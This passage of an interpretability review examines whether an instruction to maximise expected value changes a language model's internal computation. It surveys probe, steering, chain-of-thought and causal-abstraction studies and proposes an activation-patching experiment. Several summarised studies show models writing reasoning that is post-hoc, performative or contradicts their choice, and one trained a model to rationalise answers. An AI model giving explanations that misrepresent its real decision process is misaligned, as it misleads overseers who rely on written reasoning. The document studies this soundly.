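Δ is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false statements. Σ describes how the states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ makes w point along Δ. A smaller λ gives more weight to directions in which states of the same class vary little, which often helps a probe separate the classes.

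For every combination of model and concept, the best steering direction at the study's main layer was closer to Δ than the best probe was. The comparison used steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so stronger steering doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues' successful direction is also a difference between averages. The weak effect of their sparse-feature direction is therefore poor evidence that a model contains information about risk that it doesn't use. Luo and colleagues looked for this gap in agents.

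### A tendency to bet more isn't a value

The direction built from bets is more like a threshold than an expected-value calculation. It came from rounds in which the model bet more or less than usual while the odds stayed the same, and adding it makes the model bet more. Lee and colleagues can't tell from this whether adding it would make the model favour a good bet over a bad one.

Adding the slot machine's direction to Gemma made it choose the riskier investments less often, so that direction isn't a general liking for risk either. Adding the direction for risky investments lowered Gemma's stakes in the slot machine. The angles between the directions predicted both effects. A large stake and an unlikely prize are different kinds of risk, and Gemma seems to handle them differently. Seven of the ten tests of this kind across the three games came out as predicted, one short of the pass mark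 the researchers had set in advance. All three failures were in the prize-wheel game, where Gemma already spun 82% of the time.

The clearest link between prompts and internal mechanisms comes from repeating the dose experiment with different modules. The researchers used the same game states and added the target module, the reward module or neither. In Gemma, each unit of dose raised the average stake by 3.6 percentage points with neither module, 4.7 with the target module and 2.2 with the reward module, so the reward module reduced the direction's effect by about 40%.

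This looks like a change of weights, because the same internal push affects the choice differently under a different instruction. A simpler explanation could be that a stake can't go below zero or above the whole balance, so the same push may have less room to act once a prompt has moved the model's usual bet. The result is also specific to Gemma. In Llama, the direction had a smaller effect with the target module than with the reward module, and that difference became uncertain when the researchers left out unreadable replies and the strongest dose.

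"Maximize your reward" had the smaller effect, whatever the cause. Lee and colleagues don't report hidden states under the rationality instruction, their only prompt that mentions maximising EV, and they don't trace a circuit from any prompt to the stake. The fall in Llama's bankruptcies from 82% to 47% could come from a weaker tendency to bet, a direct association between the word "stopping" and the option to stop, or some use of the stated EV. The first possibility would be fairly easy to check by measuring the direction built from Llama's bets with and without the instruction.

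## Whether the written calculation and explanation reflect the decision

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its hidden states, so they see only the text it writes. A model that would have taken a gamble anyway can still look as if it followed an instruction to maximise EV if it writes that 0.5 × 100 = 50 and notes that $50 is more than $40.

When the calculation comes before the choice, style and computation can't be fully separated, because the model reads its own "50" as input before it answers. Let T be whatever the model writes before choosing. Then

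P(gamble) = Σ P(T) × P(gamble | T)

where the sum runs over all the texts the model might write. An instruction can change how likely each text is, or how the model chooses once it has written one. Suppose a model gambles 90% of the time after writing out both EVs and 40% of the time otherwise. Without the instruction it writes them out in 20% of its answers, so it gambles 50% of the time overall. If the instruction raises that 20% to 90%, it gambles 85% of the time, although it responds to any given text exactly as before.

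Even the wording of a model's reasoning can affect its accuracy. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had another model paraphrase the unfinished reasoning of nine reasoning models without changing the content, then let the original models continue. Their accuracy fell. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which usually help a model catch its mistakes.

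A model can also write a calculation to justify a choice it has already made. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to do this. They put the correct answer in each training prompt and asked for plausible reasoning, but trained the model to write the same reasoning text as in ordinary training. Identical reasoning can therefore either lead to an answer or justify one already chosen, and a reader can't tell which happened from the text.

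*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that replacing a model's reasoning with text of similar length from another problem lowered the probability of its original answer, on average, in every model tested. So these models weren't just using the extra tokens for silent computation. But this is weak evidence that they needed their original reasoning, since irrelevant reasoning might also mislead a model that didn't need it.

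### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

If a model has already chosen before it writes its reasoning, a probe may be able to detect the choice at that point. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They built a probe from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using the difference between the average state before a "yes" and the average before a "no". They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

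| Question | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 |

The probes did worst on the logic questions, where written reasoning generally helped most. Written reasoning raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on those questions from 65% to 90% but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. Similarly, a model that can compare two expected values in a single pass may have chosen the gamble before it starts to write, while one that can't would have to work out its choice as it writes.

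But a probe can predict a choice the model hasn't made yet. If the model always calculates correctly, the numbers in the prompt determine its choice, and the probe may be combining those numbers itself.

Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the models reasoned. This often reversed the answer, more often than adding random directions of the same size. The models then tended to justify the new answer with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or to state true premises and draw a conclusion that didn't follow. With a gamble, a model might similarly write "0.5 × 100 = 30" to justify taking the $40, or correctly calculate $50 and take the $40 anyway. However, the researchers added the direction at every token the model wrote, which could have changed the answer by changing the reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that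 the hidden state before the reasoning had settled the answer.

A probe in the middle of the reasoning may also detect what the model is about to write rather than what it will decide. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its hidden state just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97% of the time. A second probe at the same place identified the final answer only 22% of the time, and chance was 19%. So if a probe detects "gamble" halfway through an EV calculation, the model may just be about to write that word.

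In a separate test, the researchers replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, where probes identified the final answer much more accurately than the next option mentioned.

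Written reasoning seems to have been necessary for the same puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B got 18% right when it answered directly, which is what guessing would give, and 51% with written reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B got 99% right with reasoning, and a probe couldn't detect its answer beforehand.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once. If that answer matches the one it gives after finishing its reasoning, the remaining text wasn't needed to reach it.

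In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished reasoning in three ways: applying a probe to all the hidden states so far, forcing an early answer, and asking a different model whether the text had reached a conclusion. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the model reading the text could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

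The mismatch score compares how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science ones, while GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. A choice between $40 and a 50% chance of $100 is easy for a large model, so its written EV calculation is probably more like its reasoning on the general-knowledge questions.

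Reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still continue long after the model has reached it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only cases where reasoning had clearly raised a model's confidence in its answer and where the model couldn't answer correctly without it. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer each time. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, depending on the task, and 13–23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's.

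In an expected-value problem, the jump might come at "50 is more than 40". Any double-checking after that would have little effect, however careful it looked. To test this, the researchers changed some numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition maths problems, either before or after the jump.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the jump | Same answer, changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
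| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When Scalena and colleagues changed the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the jump, leaving the model no unaltered text to rely on. When they changed the later numbers, they left the original derivation in place. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, although they describe the later text as having little or no influence. The model may not need this text to reach its answer, but the text can still affect that answer.

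An early answer isn't always visible in the hidden states either. In one problem in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), about which of five runners is fastest, the measured probability of the right answer was 0.97 from the first step, and the model then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic. In another, about the minimum value of an expression, the model wrote the key inequality while the measured probability of the answer was still 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16. The measure may therefore show when a model is ready to print an answer rather than when it has worked the answer out.

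### Changing one number

The most direct way to test whether a model's choice depends on its written EV calculation is to change the result. After the model has written "0.5 × 100 = 50", researchers could replace the 50 with 30, delete whatever follows and let the model continue. If the choice does depend on the calculation, the model should now take the $40 instead of the gamble.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of test on thousands of problems that the models had originally solved correctly. The table shows how often a changed number led to a wrong final answer.

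| Model | Easy word problems | Long arithmetic expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 12% | about 78% |

When their written reasoning contained an error, the models still nearly always reached the right answer on easy problems, but they usually followed the error on hard ones. The size of the error hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it. Errors early in the reasoning affected the answer more than later ones. A reasoning-trained DeepSeek model followed errors less often than the other two models, at rates of 3–17% across three sets of tasks.

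A model could rely on its written calculation for some gambles and not for others. Multiplying 0.5 by 100 is easy, so a model that still gambles after the written answer is changed to 30 may have worked out the correct product itself. A choice between a 37% chance of $83 and a sure $31 would be a better test, because the multiplication is harder. If the written product is changed from $30.71 to $32, a model that relies on its text should switch from the $31 to the gamble.

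If the choice doesn't change, the model may have ignored the written number, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it because the number mattered. Jia and Mu used another model to distinguish these cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. The share of answers that went wrong didn't depend on that wording.

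Changing part of a written calculation can also leave the model's answer the same because the text contains the same information twice. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how Olmo-3-7B adds numbers with written working. Blocking the model's attention to the step where it used a carried digit did no more harm than blocking a random step. Blocking the step before it as well, where the model had usually worked out the carry, did more harm than blocking a random pair of steps. An EV answer often repeats information in the same way, as in "0.5 × 100 = 50" followed by "50 is greater than 40". If only the first 50 is changed, the model could still base its choice on the second.

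Dalton also tried to change the carry inside the network. Probes could read the carry from the hidden states, but copying in hidden states from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. Giving a model different written working, however, reliably changed its results. Dalton compared three successive training stages of Olmo, and all three were more accurate with working written by the last stage than with working from the earlier two. Given the same working, the three stages did about equally well.

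### Replacing a sentence

Inserting an error creates text that the model would probably never have written. Resampling avoids this by going back to the start of a sentence and letting the model write a new one. Researchers can repeat this many times and compare the final answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow sentences with a different meaning.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, with 100 continuations for each comparison. Sentences that set out or reconsidered a plan generally affected the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. If the same holds for gambles, "I should compare the expected values" would affect the choice more than "0.5 × 100 = 50". This is plausible because a model that has decided to compare expected values will usually reach the same product however it phrases the calculation. An instruction to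 maximise expected value might therefore affect the choice mainly through the first sentence.

von Recum and colleagues combined inserted text with repeated sampling. They interrupted correct reasoning at five points with one of seven changes, including a wrong step, an invented fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then sampled eight continuations. Most of the models gave the right answer in at least five of the eight for nearly every problem, and larger models recovered better. But irrelevant or misleading text could make the reasoning more than three times as long. Recovery therefore doesn't prove that the text had no influence, since a model may have to do a good deal of extra work to get back to the same answer.

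### Correct arithmetic that doesn't decide the choice

All of these tests concern whether the text affects the answer. A simpler problem is that an EV calculation can be correct and affect the model's thinking without explaining why the model chose one option over another.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, published in August 2025, has the clearest example. The prompt defined value as the size of the gain and asked for the action with the highest EV. The actions were a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three had an EV of 0.5. When the models could answer that the actions were equally good, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave that answer in all 200 trials and the conversational GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one, o3 took the sure 0.5 in all 199 valid trials and GPT-4o in all 200.

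All three actions maximise EV, so o3's sample solution decides between them by treating the risk-free option as a natural tie-breaker, though the prompt contains no instruction to do so. This may not be the real cause of its choices, because the printed prompt lists the risk-free option first, and a preference for the first option would have produced the same choices.

Other models don't always break ties this way. In Marks and Vollberg's main test, GPT-5-nano gambled on ties least often, but still did so 14% of the time. It gambled on 44% of ties in a condition that presented the questions together.

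The August 2025 study also put the same three gambles into stories, where the written EV calculations explained even less of the models' choices. In two military scenarios, o3 correctly calculated that every option had an EV of 0.5, then chose to send forces in one and to negotiate in the other, giving a different strategic argument each time. In a story about a championship game, the five models together chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. How often the models calculated EVs was not significantly related to how much the story changed their choices.

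*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* covers choices that EV can settle, unlike ties. It examined 13,538 answers in which a model had not chosen the option with the highest EV. All but three of the models stated an EV in at least 93% of these answers, and the stated EV was rarely wrong. The models weren't disobeying instructions, because the prompts didn't tell them to maximise EV. But the results show that models often calculate EV correctly and then choose on other grounds.

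Newer models in the study more often acted on the figure, which fits the greater consistency that Ge and colleagues found in reasoning models. They may also calculate a different quantity. Given a fund with an equal chance of growing by 12% or 2% a year, GPT-5.6 worked out the expected value after ten years:

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16

Compounding the average return of 7% gives only 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97. Either figure could reasonably appear in an answer as "the expected value", and the two could lead to different choices of investment.

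A model's written reasoning sometimes contradicts its choice. In an example from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Qwen3-4B, playing a character, wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then answered "later". Written reasoning can also fail to remove influences that it never mentions. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing an investment, the order of the options affected all four models' choices more strongly. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated bias towards one position rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen 3 8B's reversed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

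### A model that learned to talk about expected value

Training can make "expected value" a common explanation without anyone asking for it. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. The model wrote its reasoning before each prediction, and the researchers rewarded it for accurate predictions. They then used GPT-4.1 to label the psychological ideas in its reasoning on new problems. Expected value was the most common (6,495 mentions), followed by risk aversion (5,210) and loss aversion (1,676).

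The reasoning clearly affected the predictions. The researchers removed the final prediction from each model's reasoning, gave the reasoning to the other model and asked it for a new prediction. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated from the average squared errors they report.

| Model making the prediction | With its own reasoning | With the other model's reasoning |
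|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 15 |
| After training | 12 | 26 |

When given the untrained model's reasoning, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, so most of the improvement came through the text. The text might have stated a conclusion, such as that most people would prefer the sure sum, which the model reading it only had to copy. Either way, training seems to have changed what the model wrote (the first factor in the equation at the start of the section) more than how it used what it had written.

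Other versions of Qwen that learned to predict people's choices directly, without reasoning, were about as accurate. When the researchers asked these models to write out their reasoning, the reasoning they wrote didn't help the untrained model at all. A model can apparently learn a decision rule well and still give an uninformative explanation of it.

Two further experiments used artificial data, so the researchers knew the correct rule. When the "people" in the data always chose the higher EV, the model's reasoning soon concentrated on EV, although risk aversion still appeared occasionally. In the other data set, people tended to prefer the less complex gamble, meaning the one with fewer possible outcomes. The model learned to predict this to within about 3 percentage points on average. Yet complexity rose only from about the 16th to about the 6th most common idea in its reasoning, behind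 several that had no effect on the choices. The model had been prompted to explain human behaviour, and it seems to have kept giving the usual explanations.

### Explanations given after the choice

An explanation written after the choice can't influence it, but it could still be accurate if the model has some access to what caused the choice. The model could also write a sensible explanation from the prompt and its answer alone, as a person might explain a stranger's choice. A standard explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, when its circuit had added the numbers differently.

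To check such explanations, researchers need to know the real reason for a choice, and one way to know it is to train that reason into the model. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions where the chosen answer was always the riskier one. Although no training example described this pattern, the model could describe it afterwards, using words such as "bold" when asked about its attitude to risk.

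Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested more precise reports in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights, so that natural light might count for twice as much as a quiet street. They then asked the models how much each feature mattered to them. The reports matched the trained weights fairly well. Training the models on examples of accurate reports made their reports more accurate, including for decisions outside that training.

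Random weights matter here because a model can't guess them from common sense or find them in the prompt, whereas an expected-value instruction gives it a rule it can repeat. The successful reports also described preferences that training had built into the network, and there is less reason to expect accurate reports about a prompt's temporary effects on the hidden states.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), from Anthropic, tested reports of hidden states more directly. Lindsey added a direction representing a particular concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. This suggests that some reports depend on the model's internal state, but such reports would be far too unreliable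 for checking whether a model had followed an instruction.

A model's claim to have maximised EV implies predictions about its choices between other gambles. Researchers would learn more by asking about something the prompt doesn't mention, such as how much the chance of winning nothing counted against the gamble. They could then compare the answer with the weights they estimate from the model's choices. But neither the choices nor even a perfect report of those weights could show whether the instruction changed the weights or led the model to use a new computation.

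## An experiment that could tell a changed computation from a changed style

To find out whether an instruction to maximise expected value changes how a model weighs considerations or makes it calculate something new, researchers would have to change an option's value inside the model and see whether its choice changes accordingly. They could do this on an open-weight model such as Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B by combining a test of choices with a strict form of activation patching.

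### Five prompts and 400 gambles

The model would see every gamble under five conditions, which differ by a single sentence.

| Condition | Added sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Shows how the model normally chooses |
| EV instruction | "Choose the option with the highest expected value." | The instruction under test |
| Neutral | "The list below gives the options in order." | Controls for extra text |
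| EV vocabulary | "Explain in expected-value terms, but choose as you like." | Controls for the phrase "expected value" |
| Cautious | "Choose the safer option." | Gives a known change of threshold for comparison |

The neutral sentence should have the same number of tokens as the EV instruction, so that the options occupy the same positions in both prompts. Researchers can check the counts with the model's tokenizer.

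Each condition runs with and without written reasoning before the answer, which is a letter. In the runs without reasoning, the model prints the letter first and then explains it in one sentence.

Ten probabilities, ten prizes and four sure sums make 400 gambles. Showing each one in both orders, under five conditions and two answer formats, takes 8,000 prompts. Most gambles should have an EV at least 20% above or below the sure sum, so that a small arithmetic error isn't mistaken for a different decision rule. A separate set of gambles should have two prizes each.

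Researchers can then fit the log-odds equation to each condition and compare the coefficients. If the EV-vocabulary prompt raises b₁ as much as the EV instruction does, the phrase rather than the objective is probably responsible for the increase. A model that obeys the cautious prompt will never gamble, so its letters can't be used to estimate b₁. Its logits are still useful, because the gap between the logits of the two letters may vary with EV even if the model always chooses the same letter.

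### Writing the rule as variables

The next step uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a network counts as carrying out a particular procedure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle about two pairs of pictures, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One procedure is to compare the pictures in each pair, then check whether the two results agree. A network carries out this procedure if each result corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect on the network's answer as changing the result has on the procedure's answer.

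The EV rule for a gamble A and a sure sum B also has intermediate results:

value of A = probability × prize

value of B = sure sum

difference = value of A − value of B

The rule chooses A if the difference is positive. To test whether a model follows it, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the model on a base prompt, such as a 50% chance of $100 against a sure $40, and on a source prompt with another gamble. They copy the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold the value of A from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. They then make the same swap in the rule on paper and compare the model's choice with the rule's.

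If the model maximises expected value, replacing its stored value for A with that of a 25% chance of $200 should change nothing, because both gambles have an EV of $50. Replacing it with the value of a 20% chance of $100 should make the model take the $40, because A would then be valued at $20. But a model that gambles whenever it has at least an even chance of winning would also switch to the $40 if its stored probability fell to 20%, so more source gambles are needed to tell the rules apart. For each rule in the table, the swapped variable is the one that rule depends on: the EV, the chance of winning or the prize.

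| Source gamble | EV rule | Gamble if the chance is at least 50% | Gamble if the prize is at least twice the sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of $200 | Gamble | $40 | Gamble |
| 20% of $100 | $40 | $40 | Gamble |
| 50% of $60 | $40 | Gamble | $40 |
| 80% of $70 | Gamble | Gamble | $40 |

All three rules gamble on the base prompt, but each has a different column. Researchers score a rule by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of N swaps after which the model makes the choice the rule predicts:

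IIA = (1/N) Σₙ 1[model's choice after swap n = rule's choice after swap n]

Half the swaps should be ones where the rule predicts a different choice. A model that ignores every swap then scores 50%.

With 1,000 independent swaps, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That margin no longer holds if researchers keep checking the score and stop when they like it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents evaluations that stay valid whenever the researchers stop.

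### What the method found in Alpaca

The hard part is finding which part of the hidden state to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. If the columns of P are a few directions at right angles to one another, the swap is

new state = base state + PPᵀ(source state − base state)

The search adjusts P, without changing the model's weights, until the model's choices after the swaps match the rule's as often as possible. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to use. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered 85% of the questions correctly.

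Wu and colleagues wrote down four procedures that would all answer every question correctly, so that answers alone couldn't distinguish them.

| Proposed procedure | Variable swapped | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower price | Whether the amount is above it | 90% | About 50% |
| Check both prices | Whether it is above one and below the other | 86% | About 50% |
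| Measure the distance from the midpoint | The midpoint of the two prices | 70% | About 60% |
| Look up the range | The two prices as a single item | 72% | About 60% |

Alpaca therefore seems to check the amount against each price. The successful swaps needed only 5–10% of the hidden state.

The directions also worked on prompts the search hadn't used. Directions learned for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94% on that range and 95% on $2.51 to $5.51. When Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the best score was still 83%. They also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. The score there reached up to 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but fell to zero on the new prompts. They also found directions that made the random network answer "dog" and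 "give".

Geiger and colleagues describe later work that reused the price task with amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Knowing where a model stored its intermediate variables helped predict whether it would get these variants right. A similar result for expected value would help predict when the instruction to maximise it will fail.

The Alpaca study shows that researchers can tell apart procedures that give identical answers, but it doesn't show that a model has a variable for expected value. Comparing two prices is much easier than multiplying a probability by a payoff, and the study never changed Alpaca's instruction from one objective to another.

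### Was the value there before the instruction?

Suppose the model ignores EV under the neutral sentence and follows it under the EV instruction. Researchers can use DAS to find where the model holds the value of A in the instructed runs. They can't do this in the neutral runs, because DAS learns from how swapping a value changes the choice, and swapping a value the model ignores doesn't change it.

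Researchers can, however, copy the source state's value from a neutral run into an instructed run, which is known to use whatever value is stored there. The choice should then follow the neutral run's gamble if the neutral run had already computed the EV and stored it in the same place, and should follow no particular pattern otherwise.

The two prompts also shift the hidden states for reasons unrelated to any one gamble. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that shifting, rotating and uniformly scaling all the states together explained much of a new prompt's effect on them. Researchers should first remove the shift by subtracting the average difference between the neutral and instructed states. They should avoid a more flexible correction because it could do the calculation itself.

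The table gives the predictions for a model that ignores EV without the instruction. The percentages are illustrative values of IIA, not results.

| Effect of the instruction | Choices | Swaps between instructed runs | Swaps from neutral to instructed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of wording | Same as under the neutral sentence | 50% | 50% |
| Change of threshold | More or fewer gambles, whatever the numbers | 50% | 50% |
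| Change of weights, with EV counting for more | Closer to EV | 90% | 85% |
| New computation | Closer to EV | 90% | 50% |

An instruction could also change how much weight the model gives to the probability or the prize without making it use EV. Both EV scores would then stay near 50%, but swapping the probability or the prize would reveal the change.

A high score in the last column is stronger evidence than a low one, because the neutral run might calculate EV but store it in a different direction, at a different token or in a later layer, where the swap would miss it. Researchers should repeat the search at every layer, both at the options' tokens and at the tokens after them. The depth at which the word "highest" stops mattering can help them estimate where the last token might start to hold a comparison.

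Moving the instruction to the end of the prompt gives a cleaner test, because the instruction then can't affect the hidden states at the options' tokens. If swapping a value at those tokens changes the choice as the EV rule predicts, the model had computed that value before it processed the instruction. If the value appears only after the instruction, the instruction may have caused the model to compute it.

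Runs with written reasoning need to be judged separately, because the model may never multiply in a single pass but do so in writing when the prompt mentions expected value. For those runs, researchers can swap the hidden states before the model writes its first word, and then replace the product it writes down, as in the tests of altered reasoning described earlier. If only the change to the text affects the choice, the instruction has led the model to carry out a new computation in its written reasoning.

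### Probes and swaps that do the sum themselves

A probe would be a useful second check on the neutral runs, but one trained to separate instructed runs from neutral ones may only detect the words "expected value". Bianco and Shiller measured how much wording could explain by training the same kind of classifier on counts of the words and word pairs in each prompt. For gambles, a simpler remedy is to train the probe to predict each gamble's EV within a single condition, where the added sentence never varies and so can't help.

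The probe may still calculate the EV itself, for instance by adding the logarithms of the probability and the prize if the model stores them. To check, researchers can train an identical probe on the probability, the prize and their logarithms instead of the model's hidden states. If it does as well, the first probe's success is no evidence that the model combined the probability and the prize. They can also shuffle the EVs among the gambles and see whether a probe learns the wrong values equally well. These checks don't settle how powerful a probe should be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note that researchers argued about this for years without resolving it.

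Swaps have the same weakness, which is less obvious. Suppose the model stores the logarithm of the probability along one direction and the logarithm of the prize along another, at right angles and on the same scale, but hasn't added them. DAS could learn the direction halfway between, which picks up their sum. To turn 50% of $100 into the value of 20% of $100, the sum has to fall by ln 0.5 − ln 0.2, about 0.92. The swap takes half of that from each logarithm:

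new probability = 0.5 × e^(−0.46) ≈ 0.32

new prize = 100 × e^(−0.46) ≈ $63

The model now represents a 32% chance of $63, which has an EV of about $20. If its later layers multiply the probability by the payoff, it takes the $40 as predicted. The IIA could therefore be perfect even if the model hadn't computed the product at the layer where the researchers claimed to find it.

One remedy is to make the same swap and ask a different question, such as "What was the chance of winning?" If the answer moves from 50% towards 32%, the swap changed the inputs and not just their product. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that only the product changed, because the model may get the probability from an earlier layer that the swap didn't touch. Gambles with two prizes are more helpful because their EV is a sum of two products, which no single direction can recover from stored probabilities and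 prizes or from their logarithms. A direction learned on some of these gambles should therefore fail on others unless the model has done the multiplication.

### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a swap can also produce the predicted choice through a part of the network that the model doesn't normally use. For example, one number in the hidden state might be 1 when the gamble is better than the sure sum and −1 when it is worse, although no later layer uses that number. A second number might be zero for every gamble, although a positive value would push the model towards the gamble and a negative value towards the sure sum.

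| | Number that nothing reads | Number that is always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Base run, good gamble | 1 | 0 |
| Source run, bad gamble | −1 | 0 |
| Base run after the swap | 0 | −1 |

The last row shows a swap along the direction halfway between the two. The model takes the sure sum, as the EV rule predicts, but only because the swap activated a number that is otherwise always zero. Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a language model layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem than swaps inside a feed-forward layer, so the gamble experiment should use the residual stream.

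Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps.

Mixing two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They found such departures from natural states with three common methods, including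 Boundless DAS. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect what later layers compute. Penalising unnatural states during the search made the departures smaller in the Alpaca setting without making the swaps less accurate.

Discarding swaps that land too far from the natural states may not remove the ones that work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which swaps relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures identified those swaps with an AUC of 0.21–0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The swaps that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to the natural states than the others.

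A better test measures what happens after the swap. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to their range in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test detected the planted pathways well (AUC 0.82–1.00) when individual neurons left their usual range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, no version of the test was reliable across models and tasks.

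In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons operating outside their usual range, so the problem may be rare in practice. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to hold the real variable, the search still succeeded on a grammar task, and about 30% of those successes depended on such neurons. The experiment on gambles should include this test, though a failure would be more informative than a pass.

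The size of a swap's effect can also mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that, on one benchmark, swapping the part of the hidden state that DAS finds typically changes the output two to three times as much as copying the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. DAS usually finds such parts because its training rewards a larger effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained it to match the effect of the whole input instead.

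For gambles, researchers should also copy the whole state at the same place as a reference. If that lowers the log-odds of gambling by 2 and copying only the learned expected-value (EV) direction lowers them by 5, the extra 3 isn't evidence that the direction captures EV especially well. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide this difference, because the model picks the same letter in both cases.

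### How flexible should the search be?

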